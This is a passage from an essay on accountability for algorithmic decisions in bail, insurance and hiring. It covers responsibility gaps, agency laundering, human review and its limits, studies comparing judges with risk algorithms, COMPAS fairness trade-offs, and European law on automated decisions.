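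We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this is unfair when a machine learns from data and the manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which software does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it.

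Suppose an employer buys a program that learns from past hiring and starts rejecting people with gaps in their employment, including a woman who left work to be a carer. The engineers never wrote such a rule, the manager who bought the program saw good test results, and the recruiter never opened the carer's application. Each of them can say, with some justification, that they didn't know enough to prevent her rejection. *Responsibility Gaps* describes such cases as a mismatch between how much responsibility we feel somebody should bear and how much our theories let us assign to anyone. Victims may then struggle to get compensation, or even an apology.

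Designers and the organisations that use their programs can foresee that mistakes will happen without foreseeing each one. If tests suggest that a program wrongly refuses 1 claim in 50, an insurer that uses it on 100,000 claims should expect about 2,000 wrong refusals. Nobody can name those patients in advance, but somebody at the insurer either accepted that number or failed to ask about it. An organisation that never tested the program has an even weaker excuse. Much of the software used in bail and insurance also doesn't learn while in use. The PSA, for example, adds up fixed points, so the people who chose those points can't claim that its scores surprised them.

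It is easier to arrange for someone to pay for a mistake than to assign blame for it. In Hart's example, the shipping company paid although the captain was the one who had been drinking. A legislature could also make insurers or employers pay for their software's mistakes without proof of fault. The organisation that pays can also investigate what went wrong and explain it.

Some cases remain in which everyone took reasonable care and a patient still lost out. Huq argues that a mistake in one case doesn't by itself establish a legal or moral wrong, and he would ask whether the system was flawed. Criminal courts, for example, accept some wrongful convictions because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty. A careful human judge can also make a mistake for which nobody deserves blame. This supports the view of Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025),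 that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts participants in the continuing debate into people who doubt that the gaps exist, people who accept them calmly and people who find them worrying. At least for bail scores and insurance claims, the gap seems narrower than Matthias suggested, and it concerns who is to blame more than who pays or who gives reasons.

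### Hiding behind the tool

Sometimes an organisation makes it look as if there is a gap when there isn't one. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with money launderers, who mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish an unpopular subject. He has the power to do it but doesn't want to anger his colleagues, so he appoints a committee of people who he knows want the same thing. When supporters of the subject complain, he says the committee decided.

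By their definition, someone launders her agency if she is responsible for some area of activity, gives another person or a process a causal part in it, and presents that person or process as, for example, neutral or reliable. Doing so must also obscure her own part in what happened, so that she fails to account for what she is responsible for. The chair may have been right to abolish the subject, but he was wrong to make it impossible for colleagues to ask for his real reasons, because they think he only has to explain why he set up a committee.

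The last part of the definition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair appoints a committee because he believes in democratic decisions, he isn't laundering his agency, even if he correctly guesses how it will vote. An employer who wants to avoid hiring carers could buy a filter that marks down gaps in employment, then tell rejected carers that an objective system had assessed them. Another employer might buy the same filter in good faith and openly defend the choice. A rejected carer gets the same email from either employer, so laundering is hard to detect from outside.

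The first real case Rubel and colleagues discuss is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that it let them aim advertisements at people in a category called "Jew hater", and that it suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook replied that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and an executive said the company had never intended or anticipated such use. That may well be true, but Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with as little human monitoring as possible, and its account of the algorithm did not explain that choice.

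### A right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to know enough to challenge decisions about them. In *The Right to Explanation*, she bases this right on "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. Someone who doesn't know the rules can do none of this. She gives the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court executes Josef K. without ever telling him the charge.

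Vredenburgh holds that a claim is a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, nothing else would protect that interest as well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. She applies the right to an explanation only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that hand out important goods. Decision-makers there owe people the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and general information about how to get a better result.

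Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that giving people evidence that something went wrong may not be enough. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father, and could learn that they had scored "red" without knowing what the test was supposed to measure or why that might be unfair.

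A harder objection is that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and one written for each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions need only describe their rules in general terms, with free experts to help people use them. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would treat her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits. It might then send her a debt notice by mistake. Anyone who knew the general method could spot the error without seeing her file or the program's code.

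General rules help less when the problem lies in one person's circumstances, as with the man who was in hospital. Vredenburgh's right to explanation gives people information they can use to contest a decision. It doesn't require a human decision-maker, and software could satisfy it if the operator published clear rules and reasons.

### Are human minds easier to read?

Huq doubts that the opacity of machines can justify a right to a human decision, because other people's minds are "just as much black boxes". Scientists have no agreed theory of how thought arises in the brain, and people often can't explain how they reached a conclusion. An ordinary criminal court may baffle a defendant without legal training as much as an algorithm would. Trade secrets law can protect a program from inspection, but employment contracts also stop people from sharing what they know.

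Machines can also be easier to test than people. An investigator can change one fact in an application, run the program again and see whether the result changes. The same test doesn't work on a recruiter who has already met the applicant, because she can't repeat that first meeting with a different CV. Engineers can also keep records that reveal tampering, choose a simpler model from the start, or build a simple approximation of a complicated one. Cox (2026) also questions arguments that rely on explanation, because human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do.

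This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a human decision-maker because they think humans are transparent. It is a much weaker reply to Vredenburgh, who says that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms and wants explanations from both. The right she defends also concerns an institution's rules, which an official can state without knowing how their own brain works.

A judge's stated reasons are useful even if they are an imperfect record of her thinking. A judge who writes that she detained a man because he had fled before will look inconsistent if she ignores the same fact in another case next week. Huq accepts that we can question people about their beliefs afterwards, and that the law copes with the risk that they will lie. An institution could similarly commit itself to a program's stated reasons, but somebody would have to defend those reasons and change the decision if they proved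 false.

### What happens when people check software

Many governments hope to solve these problems by requiring a person to check the software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

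Green argues that people are bad at the job these policies give them. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces this bias somewhat but doesn't remove it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were, although nobody had ordered them to accept the matches.

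Explanations don't reliably help reviewers. In several experiments that Green cites, explanations made people trust a program's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes. The same explanation might therefore mislead a busy reviewer even if it helps a rejected applicant, who has good reason to look for flaws.

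Reviewers can also disagree with software too often or in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Huq reports studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding it. He notes that sentencing differences between federal judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made sentencing guidelines optional in 2005. That example is weaker because a sentence, unlike a prediction, can't be checked against a later event.

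Newer research on courts, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed in 2026, is more favourable to human reviewers and has so far found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Green himself mentions one contrary case, in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors. His evidence is enough to reject the assumption that human checks generally work, but not to show that they never can. Most of it comes from risk scores and other simple outputs. A language model that writes a persuasive paragraph with each recommendation could make automation bias worse, given how people responded to explanations in the older experiments.

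### How good must a reviewer be?

The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Let p be the share of a program's recommendations that are right. A reviewer corrects a share h of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. After her review, the share of correct decisions is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h.

This is higher than p only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the program is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

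Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of a program's recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If she corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones, she fixes 40 mistakes and makes 45. If the program were right only 70% of the time, the same rates would mean she fixed 120 mistakes and made 35. Human review therefore helps most with poor software, which an institution arguably shouldn't be using.

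The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a wrong refusal in place does three times as much harm as overturning a right one, the reviewer needs a ratio of only three to one with the better program. The formula also covers only accuracy, not the value of being heard, though a reviewer who merely defers to the machine doesn't give people a hearing either.

### Making institutions justify the tool

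Green's second complaint is that a weak safeguard makes bad tools look acceptable. He discusses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his COMPAS score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that is never supposed to do so.

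He proposes that before using a tool, a public agency should have to publish a report showing that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision is suitable for an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses outright, and suggests face recognition by police as one. Software could do most of the decision-making where a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy. Humans should decide alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor, and also in mixed cases unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

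Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to combine people and software would first test the combination on members of the public and then on the officials who would use it. A democratic body would have to approve the report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018.

This standard is demanding. Dane County would have trouble showing from the interim results of its trial that the PSA improved its judge's decisions. A critic could object that Green asks more of the tool than of the judge, who never had to prove that his unaided decisions were good. A strict burden of proof could also keep out a tool that is only slightly better than current practice, because small improvements are hard to demonstrate.

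The proposal moves responsibility to the people who choose the software, which makes agency laundering harder. But it was written for governments, and insurers and employers don't answer to a city council, so a regulator would have to take on that role. It also judges a tool by its results across many cases, which is little help to someone whose circumstances the tool leaves out.

### Blame for the nearest person

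A reviewer may do little to improve decisions and still take the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technology and sacrifices the human closest to it, according to a notice about her work from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business. *This morning's Observer column*, a newspaper piece about the idea, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

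Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a black man solely because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame because he could and should have checked the match, but he hadn't chosen to buy a system that was nearly always wrong.

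An organisation can deflect blame for an automated decision by presenting the software as a neutral decider (agency laundering) or by pointing to the employee who works with it (a crumple zone), and it may do both. Green notes that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion for staff to review. Requiring a human to sign every decision can make deflecting blame easier, because there will always be an employee who signed.

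Blame can also move upwards, from judges to legislators, as seems to have happened when Kentucky's legislature recommended release. That was probably good for defendants, so people aren't always better off with a decision-maker who bears all the blame. A reviewer who is blamed for approving bad claims but not for refusing good ones has a reason to refuse.

### When appearance and reality differ

People often can't tell whether a human had any influence on the decision in their case. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish how much a human is actually involved from how much one seems to be. They count a human as involved only if that person has some meaningful discretion over the particular case.

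| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A human seems to be involved | "manifest humanity" | "skeuomorphic humanity" |
| No human seems to be involved | "faux automation" | "full automation" |

An ordinary trial is an example of manifest humanity. Skeuomorphic humanity, named after design features that imitate an older material or technology, would include a chatbot that customers mistake for a member of staff. In faux automation, people secretly do work that looks automatic, as when a remote driver steers a delivery robot. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect companies to have reasons for both pretences, since the appearance of human involvement reassures customers and a claim of full automation may impress investors.

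They mainly worry that people who misunderstand the process can't challenge it properly. A patient who gets a refusal signed by a doctor may assume the doctor read her notes, and so see no point in asking for a human to look at them. If the doctor only clicked a button, her case is an example of skeuomorphic humanity, even though a real person was present. An applicant who receives an instant rejection by email might blame an algorithm when a prejudiced recruiter made the decision. She would then ask for an audit of the software, which would find nothing wrong.

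Voters can make the same mistake. If people believe that humans still decide bail or insurance claims, they may never debate whether software should. Even a token human check can make an algorithmic court seem fair, so institutions stand to benefit from the confusion. Telling people who or what decided their case would help, but human influence comes in degrees, which the table simplifies. For example, a doctor who "reviewed" a decision may have studied it for an hour or only glanced at it.

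### What a real review needs

A review is only a formality unless the reviewer has time, information, the authority to reverse the decision, and freedom from punishment for doing so.

A reviewer's time is the easiest thing to check. A reviewer with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm a date but not to read a medical history. In the opinion piece *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would have had no need to automate. Clyde overlooks the option of automating only approvals, but the argument explains why managers may be tempted to hire too few reviewers.

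The reviewer also needs information that the software didn't have, or she can do little except repeat its calculation. For the man who missed court, this means his own account and the hospital's records. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, so an employer or insurer could hide the machine's answer from an appeal reviewer until she has reached a view.

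Under European guidance quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, a reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". Formal authority isn't enough if it is hard to use. Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval whenever they override a tool, according to Green. This might prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it. An agency could reduce that effect by asking for a short reason whether staff agree or override. A target for staying close to the software's predictions, like the one naviHealth allegedly set, would defeat the purpose of human review.

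How often reviewers disagree with the software is a poor test of whether they are doing their job. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human almost always agrees with the software. But reviewers should rarely disagree with a very accurate program, and if they were required to disagree more often, they could do so by overturning cases at random. An institution could learn more by slipping in some files with known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

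### Who gets a human?

Good review is expensive, so it matters who receives it. In *Analog Privilege* (2024), the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque describes an "unearned ability to bypass AI" and get personal treatment from humans instead. One of her examples comes from a parent involved with American child welfare services. Families who use public insurance for mental health care leave records that a predictive system can count against them, but the system has no record of the care when richer families pay a private therapist for the same problem.

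In hiring, someone whose uncle knows the manager can get her CV straight onto the manager's desk, while other applicants go through an automated filter. Lévesque concedes that such favours are much older than AI, but argues that automation gives them a new form, because well-connected people can show their complexity to another person while everyone else has to fit the system's categories. She also discusses litigants who can afford a human lawyer and prominent social media users whose posts get human review.

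Human treatment isn't always better, and Lévesque distinguishes harmful systems from helpful ones. Automated border gates began as a perk for frequent flyers, while less privileged travellers queued for a human officer. A poor family may also face more scrutiny from caseworkers and police than it wants. Privileged people seem to have a choice, along with a human who has time to listen.

A right to human review could reduce this inequality or preserve it, depending on whether people have to ask for the review. If they do, better-off people will probably ask more often. Having a person review every refusal would avoid this. But in Medicare Advantage, for example, only 12% of refusals now lead to an appeal, so reviewing all of them would mean about eight times as many files. Unless insurers hired more staff, reviewers would have about an eighth as much time for each file.

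## If an algorithm makes fewer errors, is a human decision still owed?

If software made fewer mistakes about bail than judges do, keeping human judges would mean more people jailed unnecessarily and more victims of crime. Anyone who defends a right to a human decision owes those people an explanation.

In 2018, as Huq describes, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes much less often. It lost accuracy and, because the decisions were about pipes, gained little of what a human judge might offer a defendant, such as a chance to explain their circumstances.

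### The New York study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* whether software could make better bail decisions than judges. They trained gradient boosted decision trees on a large set of cases that New York City courts heard from 2008 to 2013, using only information the judge had at the hearing. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant has missed court before, and estimates a risk for each final group. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

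As in Dane County, the records couldn't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A jailed man might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the record omits, such as a plan to leave town.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the way courts assign cases. Courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of those released miss court, while a stricter judge releases 80 of another 100 and 15 miss court. The program picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Their outcomes are known because the judge released them. If 7 of those 10 missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did. The program would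 have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 4 fewer defendants missing court.

In one simulation of bail decisions, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court couldn't get both gains in full, but it could choose a balance between them. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

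These figures come from a simulation, not from a court that let the program decide. They also don't cover cases where a judge sees a score but still makes the decision. In the Dane County trial, showing judges a score made little difference to the error rate. A tool that only adds up points for nine factors, like the PSA, may produce a smaller improvement than a program that combines many decision trees.

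In a later, more cautious claim, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that people find it hard to reason about probabilities, which makes such predictions difficult even for experienced judges.

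### How much judges differ

Judges can disagree about similar defendants for different reasons. One judge may jail more people than another because she worries more about crime, even if both would rank the defendants' risk in the same order. Two judges may also jail the same number of people but choose different ones, because one is better at predicting who will miss court.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured judges' skill separately from their strictness. It studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to jail more people would do as well as it did on this test. She would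 do better or worse only if she was better or worse at predicting misconduct. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers used data on defendants released by other judges to estimate how those people would have behaved.

On average, judges increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, when they overrode the algorithm. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

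Less skilled judges also treated similar defendants differently depending on what had happened in other people's cases. If a judge had recently heard a case in which police had arrested a defendant on release for a serious violent offence, she became much more likely to jail people with low risk scores, and her decisions became no more accurate.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In an article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that the best judges have something like local knowledge of the defendant or the circumstances. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence for this. They built a second program to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so the unrecorded facts they used probably helped. The less skilled judges did worse than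 theirs. In a survey, the skilled judges put much more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were also much more likely to order treatment or counselling.

This is good evidence that a human who weighs someone's circumstances can improve on a score, but weaker evidence for a general right to a human decision. The study covered 62 judges, so the best tenth are about six people, and a defendant who insisted on a human decision would usually get one of the other 56. He would also have trouble picking out the best judges, who resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

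Sunstein also warns that algorithms often beat people by only a little. In the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%. Over 1,000 patients, the formulas would make 50 fewer mistakes, a worthwhile gain, but would still get 270 patients wrong. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict, from years of detailed data, how children and their families would be doing when the children turned 15. None was very accurate, and for single events, such as whether a child's main carer had lost a job, they did only slightly better than chance.

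### A right to a better decision

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 go on to do what the score predicts. Huq also requires that the program not rely on flawed data, that it meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details of this last requirement for later work. He thinks many of the tools that governments now use are highly flawed, but that the remedy is better programs.

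Huq has some legal support for judging a system by its overall error rate rather than by a single mistake. The US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even in death penalty cases. By that standard, a defendant misjudged by a good program is in the same position as one misjudged by a careful jury, and a program that makes fewer errors than a human does better.

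Coglianese, who endorses Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review, calls this a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If machines do better in the ways that matter, he sees at least a presumption against a right to a worse decision from a human. Speed could be one of those ways, since some people now wait years for a government agency to decide their case. He also wants agencies to test their tools before using them and audit them repeatedly afterwards.

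A right to a better decision can't entitle everyone to the best decision-maker, because a city's few best judges could not hear all its bail cases. It can only require the institution to choose a good system. That may protect the public well, but it gives a defendant little basis to object when a generally accurate system gets his case wrong.

### What the prediction leaves out

An algorithm can be accurate only about the outcome it predicts, and justice may require more than predicting that outcome. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, use the example of criminal sentencing. Whether someone is guilty can have a correct answer, but the right length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for and how much the risk of reoffending should count. The sentence also changes that risk. A man who learns a trade in prison may be less likely to reoffend than one who doesn't,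 so nobody can check afterwards whether a five-year sentence was "accurate".

Bail suits an algorithm better because the law gives judges a narrower question to decide. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only a defendant's risk of misconduct, and in New York they decide on the risk that the defendant will miss court. But Kleinberg and colleagues accept that judges may also care about things their program doesn't predict, such as racial inequity, and they had to allow for this when claiming that the program did better than judges.

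In hiring, too, Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode algorithmic recommendations made worse hires overall. This is evidence against trusting a manager's instincts, but only to the extent that the study measured what the employer wanted. An employer can't use a prediction of how long people will stay in a call centre to identify who will help a struggling colleague.

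Huq agrees that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks include much of what courts decide at trial. He also accepts that human decisions can help the law to develop, because a judge, unlike a program, doesn't need a fully specified goal. He sees this as a reason for some institutions to keep human decision-makers, but he doesn't think it gives individuals a right to one. Huq, Solove and Matsumi would all keep machines away from moral judgements, so their disagreement is partly about which decisions involve them. Huq treats bail as mainly a prediction problem, while Solove and Matsumi worry that calling a decision a prediction hides the moral judgement in it.

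Legislators can also decide that the prediction should not matter. As first enacted, New York's bail reform released people arrested for nonviolent crimes regardless of their risk, according to Yale Scientific, which cites a report that this could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 43%. That is about the same as the largest reduction in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, which, unlike the reform, held crime constant. Julia Dressel, who has studied risk scores, told the magazine that decisions before trial shouldn't depend on a person's risk at all. If she is right, even a perfectly accurate prediction would not justify jailing anyone before trial.

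### COMPAS and unequal errors

Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races. Researchers then showed mathematically that both claims could be true, and that a program can rarely avoid this conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates.

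Suppose that 40% of people in group A and 20% of people in group B would reoffend. In both groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk and 10% of people labeled low-risk would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 600 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 360 | 120 |
| Labelled high-risk but don't reoffend | 240 | 80 |
| All who don't reoffend | 600 | 800 |
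| Share of those who don't reoffend labelled high-risk | 40% | 10% |

The "high-risk" label means the same thing in both groups, but someone in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to receive it as a similar person in the other group. A court could equalise these rates only by letting the label mean something different for each group or by accepting worse predictions.

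Huq regards this as an equity problem that human judges would not solve, because they would make more errors and those errors can be just as unequal. The arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people by risk, but the 40% and 20% figures may be misleading if they count arrests and the police watch one group more closely. Solove and Matsumi argue more broadly that an accurate picture of a biased society will contain its biases.

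The dispute also led people to ask how accurate COMPAS was. It uses more than 130 variables but predicts no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. People may do worse on rarer outcomes, because they often fail to allow for that rarity. In a well-known set of COMPAS data, police rearrested 48% of people for some crime but only 11% for a violent one. Even so, a court can't assume that buying software will reduce its errors.

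### One program, many decisions

One program can repeat the same mistake far more often than one person can. Solove and Matsumi argue that inconsistent bias does less harm, and that a program's speed and consistency can make bias worse.

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers whose recruiters each wrongly reject 30% of suitable people. If the recruiters make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten employers instead use one program that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable people and gives her the same result each time, the chance is 20%. The program makes fewer errors, but far more suitable people are rejected by all ten employers. The real difference would be smaller, since recruiters share prejudices and employers use different programs. Solove and Matsumi add that software can disfavour people for traits such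 as height or eye colour, and someone rejected everywhere for such a trait may have no discrimination claim.

Consistency also makes mistakes easier to correct. If ten employers use the same algorithm, an engineer who finds a mistake can fix it for all of them at once, which nobody can do for ten recruiters. Huq and Coglianese rely on this advantage. Their argument works only if somebody looks for the mistake and has a reason to fix it, and employers who never hear again from the people they reject may have little reason to.

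### Can people and software decide together?

Solove and Matsumi doubt that anyone yet knows how to combine a human's knowledge of a case with a program's accuracy, which might spare a court from choosing between them. They call this idea the "Better Together Argument." A policy that combines the consistency of software with the flexibility of people has to specify which should prevail when they conflict. Warnings may not help much either. In an experiment Solove and Matsumi describe, the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin's supreme court requires judges to see had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

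It is also hard to predict how well people and algorithms will perform together from how accurate each is alone. Albright (2024) found that algorithmic recommendations in Kentucky changed judges' incentives as well as their information. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which seeing an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also received information about the context.

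Their own results give more reason for hope than Solove and Matsumi's argument, since a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. They conclude that a single policy on overrides may not suit every judge, and that courts might train or constrain the less skilled ones. Letting only the best judges depart from the recommendation would probably make decisions more accurate, but a defendant with an unusual excuse would then have to be assigned one of those judges before the excuse could count.

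### A thousand decisions

Suppose a court makes 1,000 bail decisions. Judges deciding alone would make 130 mistakes, and an algorithm would make 100. If defendants can ask a judge to review the algorithm's decision, the judge corrects 20 mistakes and makes 5 new ones, which leaves 85. Defendants whom the algorithm released have no reason to ask for a review, so all 20 corrections free someone who shouldn't be in jail, and all 5 new mistakes release someone who should be.

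| Who decides | Wrongly jailed | Wrongly released | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 78 | 52 | 130 |
| Algorithm | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Algorithm, with review on request | 40 | 45 | 85 |

Someone who only wants the fewest mistakes will choose the algorithm with review. But the two kinds of mistake harm different people. Compared with the algorithm alone, review spares 20 defendants from wrongful detention and exposes the public to 5 more wrongful releases. Review therefore does more good than harm only if a wrongful release is less than four times as bad as a wrongful detention. Someone who thinks it much worse for the state to jail an innocent person than to fail to prevent a crime will favour review, while someone concerned mainly with victims of violence may prefer the algorithm alone. Judges deciding alone make more mistakes of both kinds, so neither person has a reason here to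 prefer them.

Another approach is to ask what someone would choose before knowing whose case it was. That person's chance of a wrong decision is 13% with a judge, 10% with the algorithm and 8.5% with review. Conversable Economist reasons this way and would prefer an algorithm for a loved one's bail decision if the judge was unknown. The choice changes when people know more about themselves. A defendant with a good excuse that no form records may do better with a judge, even though judges make more errors on average.

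Switching to the algorithm would reduce the total number of mistakes but make things worse for some people. Suppose 70 of the judges' mistakes are in cases the algorithm also gets wrong. The switch then corrects 60 mistakes but adds 30 new ones in cases the judges would have decided correctly. The man who was in hospital could easily be among the 30. If institutions must be able to justify their decisions to each person, the court has to tell him why he is in jail when a judge would have sent him home. It can say that more people would otherwise have suffered the same mistake. This answer is easier to accept if he can also ask for a review.

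A hearing may also have value apart from its outcome, and review on request offers one to every defendant who wants it. But someone who believes that a human must consider every defendant's case, requested or not, will be satisfied only if judges decide. In this example, the court would then wrongly jail 38 more people than it would with review on request, and wrongly release 7 more. Few people would accept these extra errors easily, though the difference would shrink if the judges were as good as the best tenth in Angelova and colleagues' study.

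Review on request may also be unequal, because some people are more likely than others to ask for it. Suppose that half of the 60 people whom the algorithm wrongly jails have a private lawyer, and that 16 of the 20 corrections go to them. Then 14 people with a private lawyer and 26 without one remain wrongly jailed. An egalitarian might object, but abolishing review would make the groups equal by putting 20 people back in jail. Automatic review would be fairer, but the judge would see many more cases in which the algorithm was right and would have to avoid overturning them. The advantage of review depends on her correcting four mistakes for every one she makes. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, nine in ten judges made matters worse when they overrode the algorithm.

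## What do laws now guarantee?

No major legal system guarantees that a human will decide every serious case. Most laws let software decide under certain conditions and give the person affected some way to reach a human afterwards. The conditions vary between countries, and a defendant, a policyholder and a job applicant in the same country can have quite different rights.

### From France in 1978 to Article 22

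The French data law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision about someone's conduct on an automated profile of his personality. Officials and private companies could use such a profile, provided it wasn't the only basis for the decision.

Later European law adopted the looser rule. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people what Shany calls a right to opt out of significant automated decisions, a provision since replaced by Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene,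 give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22 therefore bars machines from making some decisions and gives people a right to contest others. An insurer that sells car policies online can try to rely on the contract exception, and a driver it refuses could then ask an employee to look at her case. Europe's data protection regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. That software could lawfully reject the woman who left work to care for her father, as long as she could ask for a human afterwards.

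A separate EU directive of 2016 covers criminal justice authorities. It bans harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

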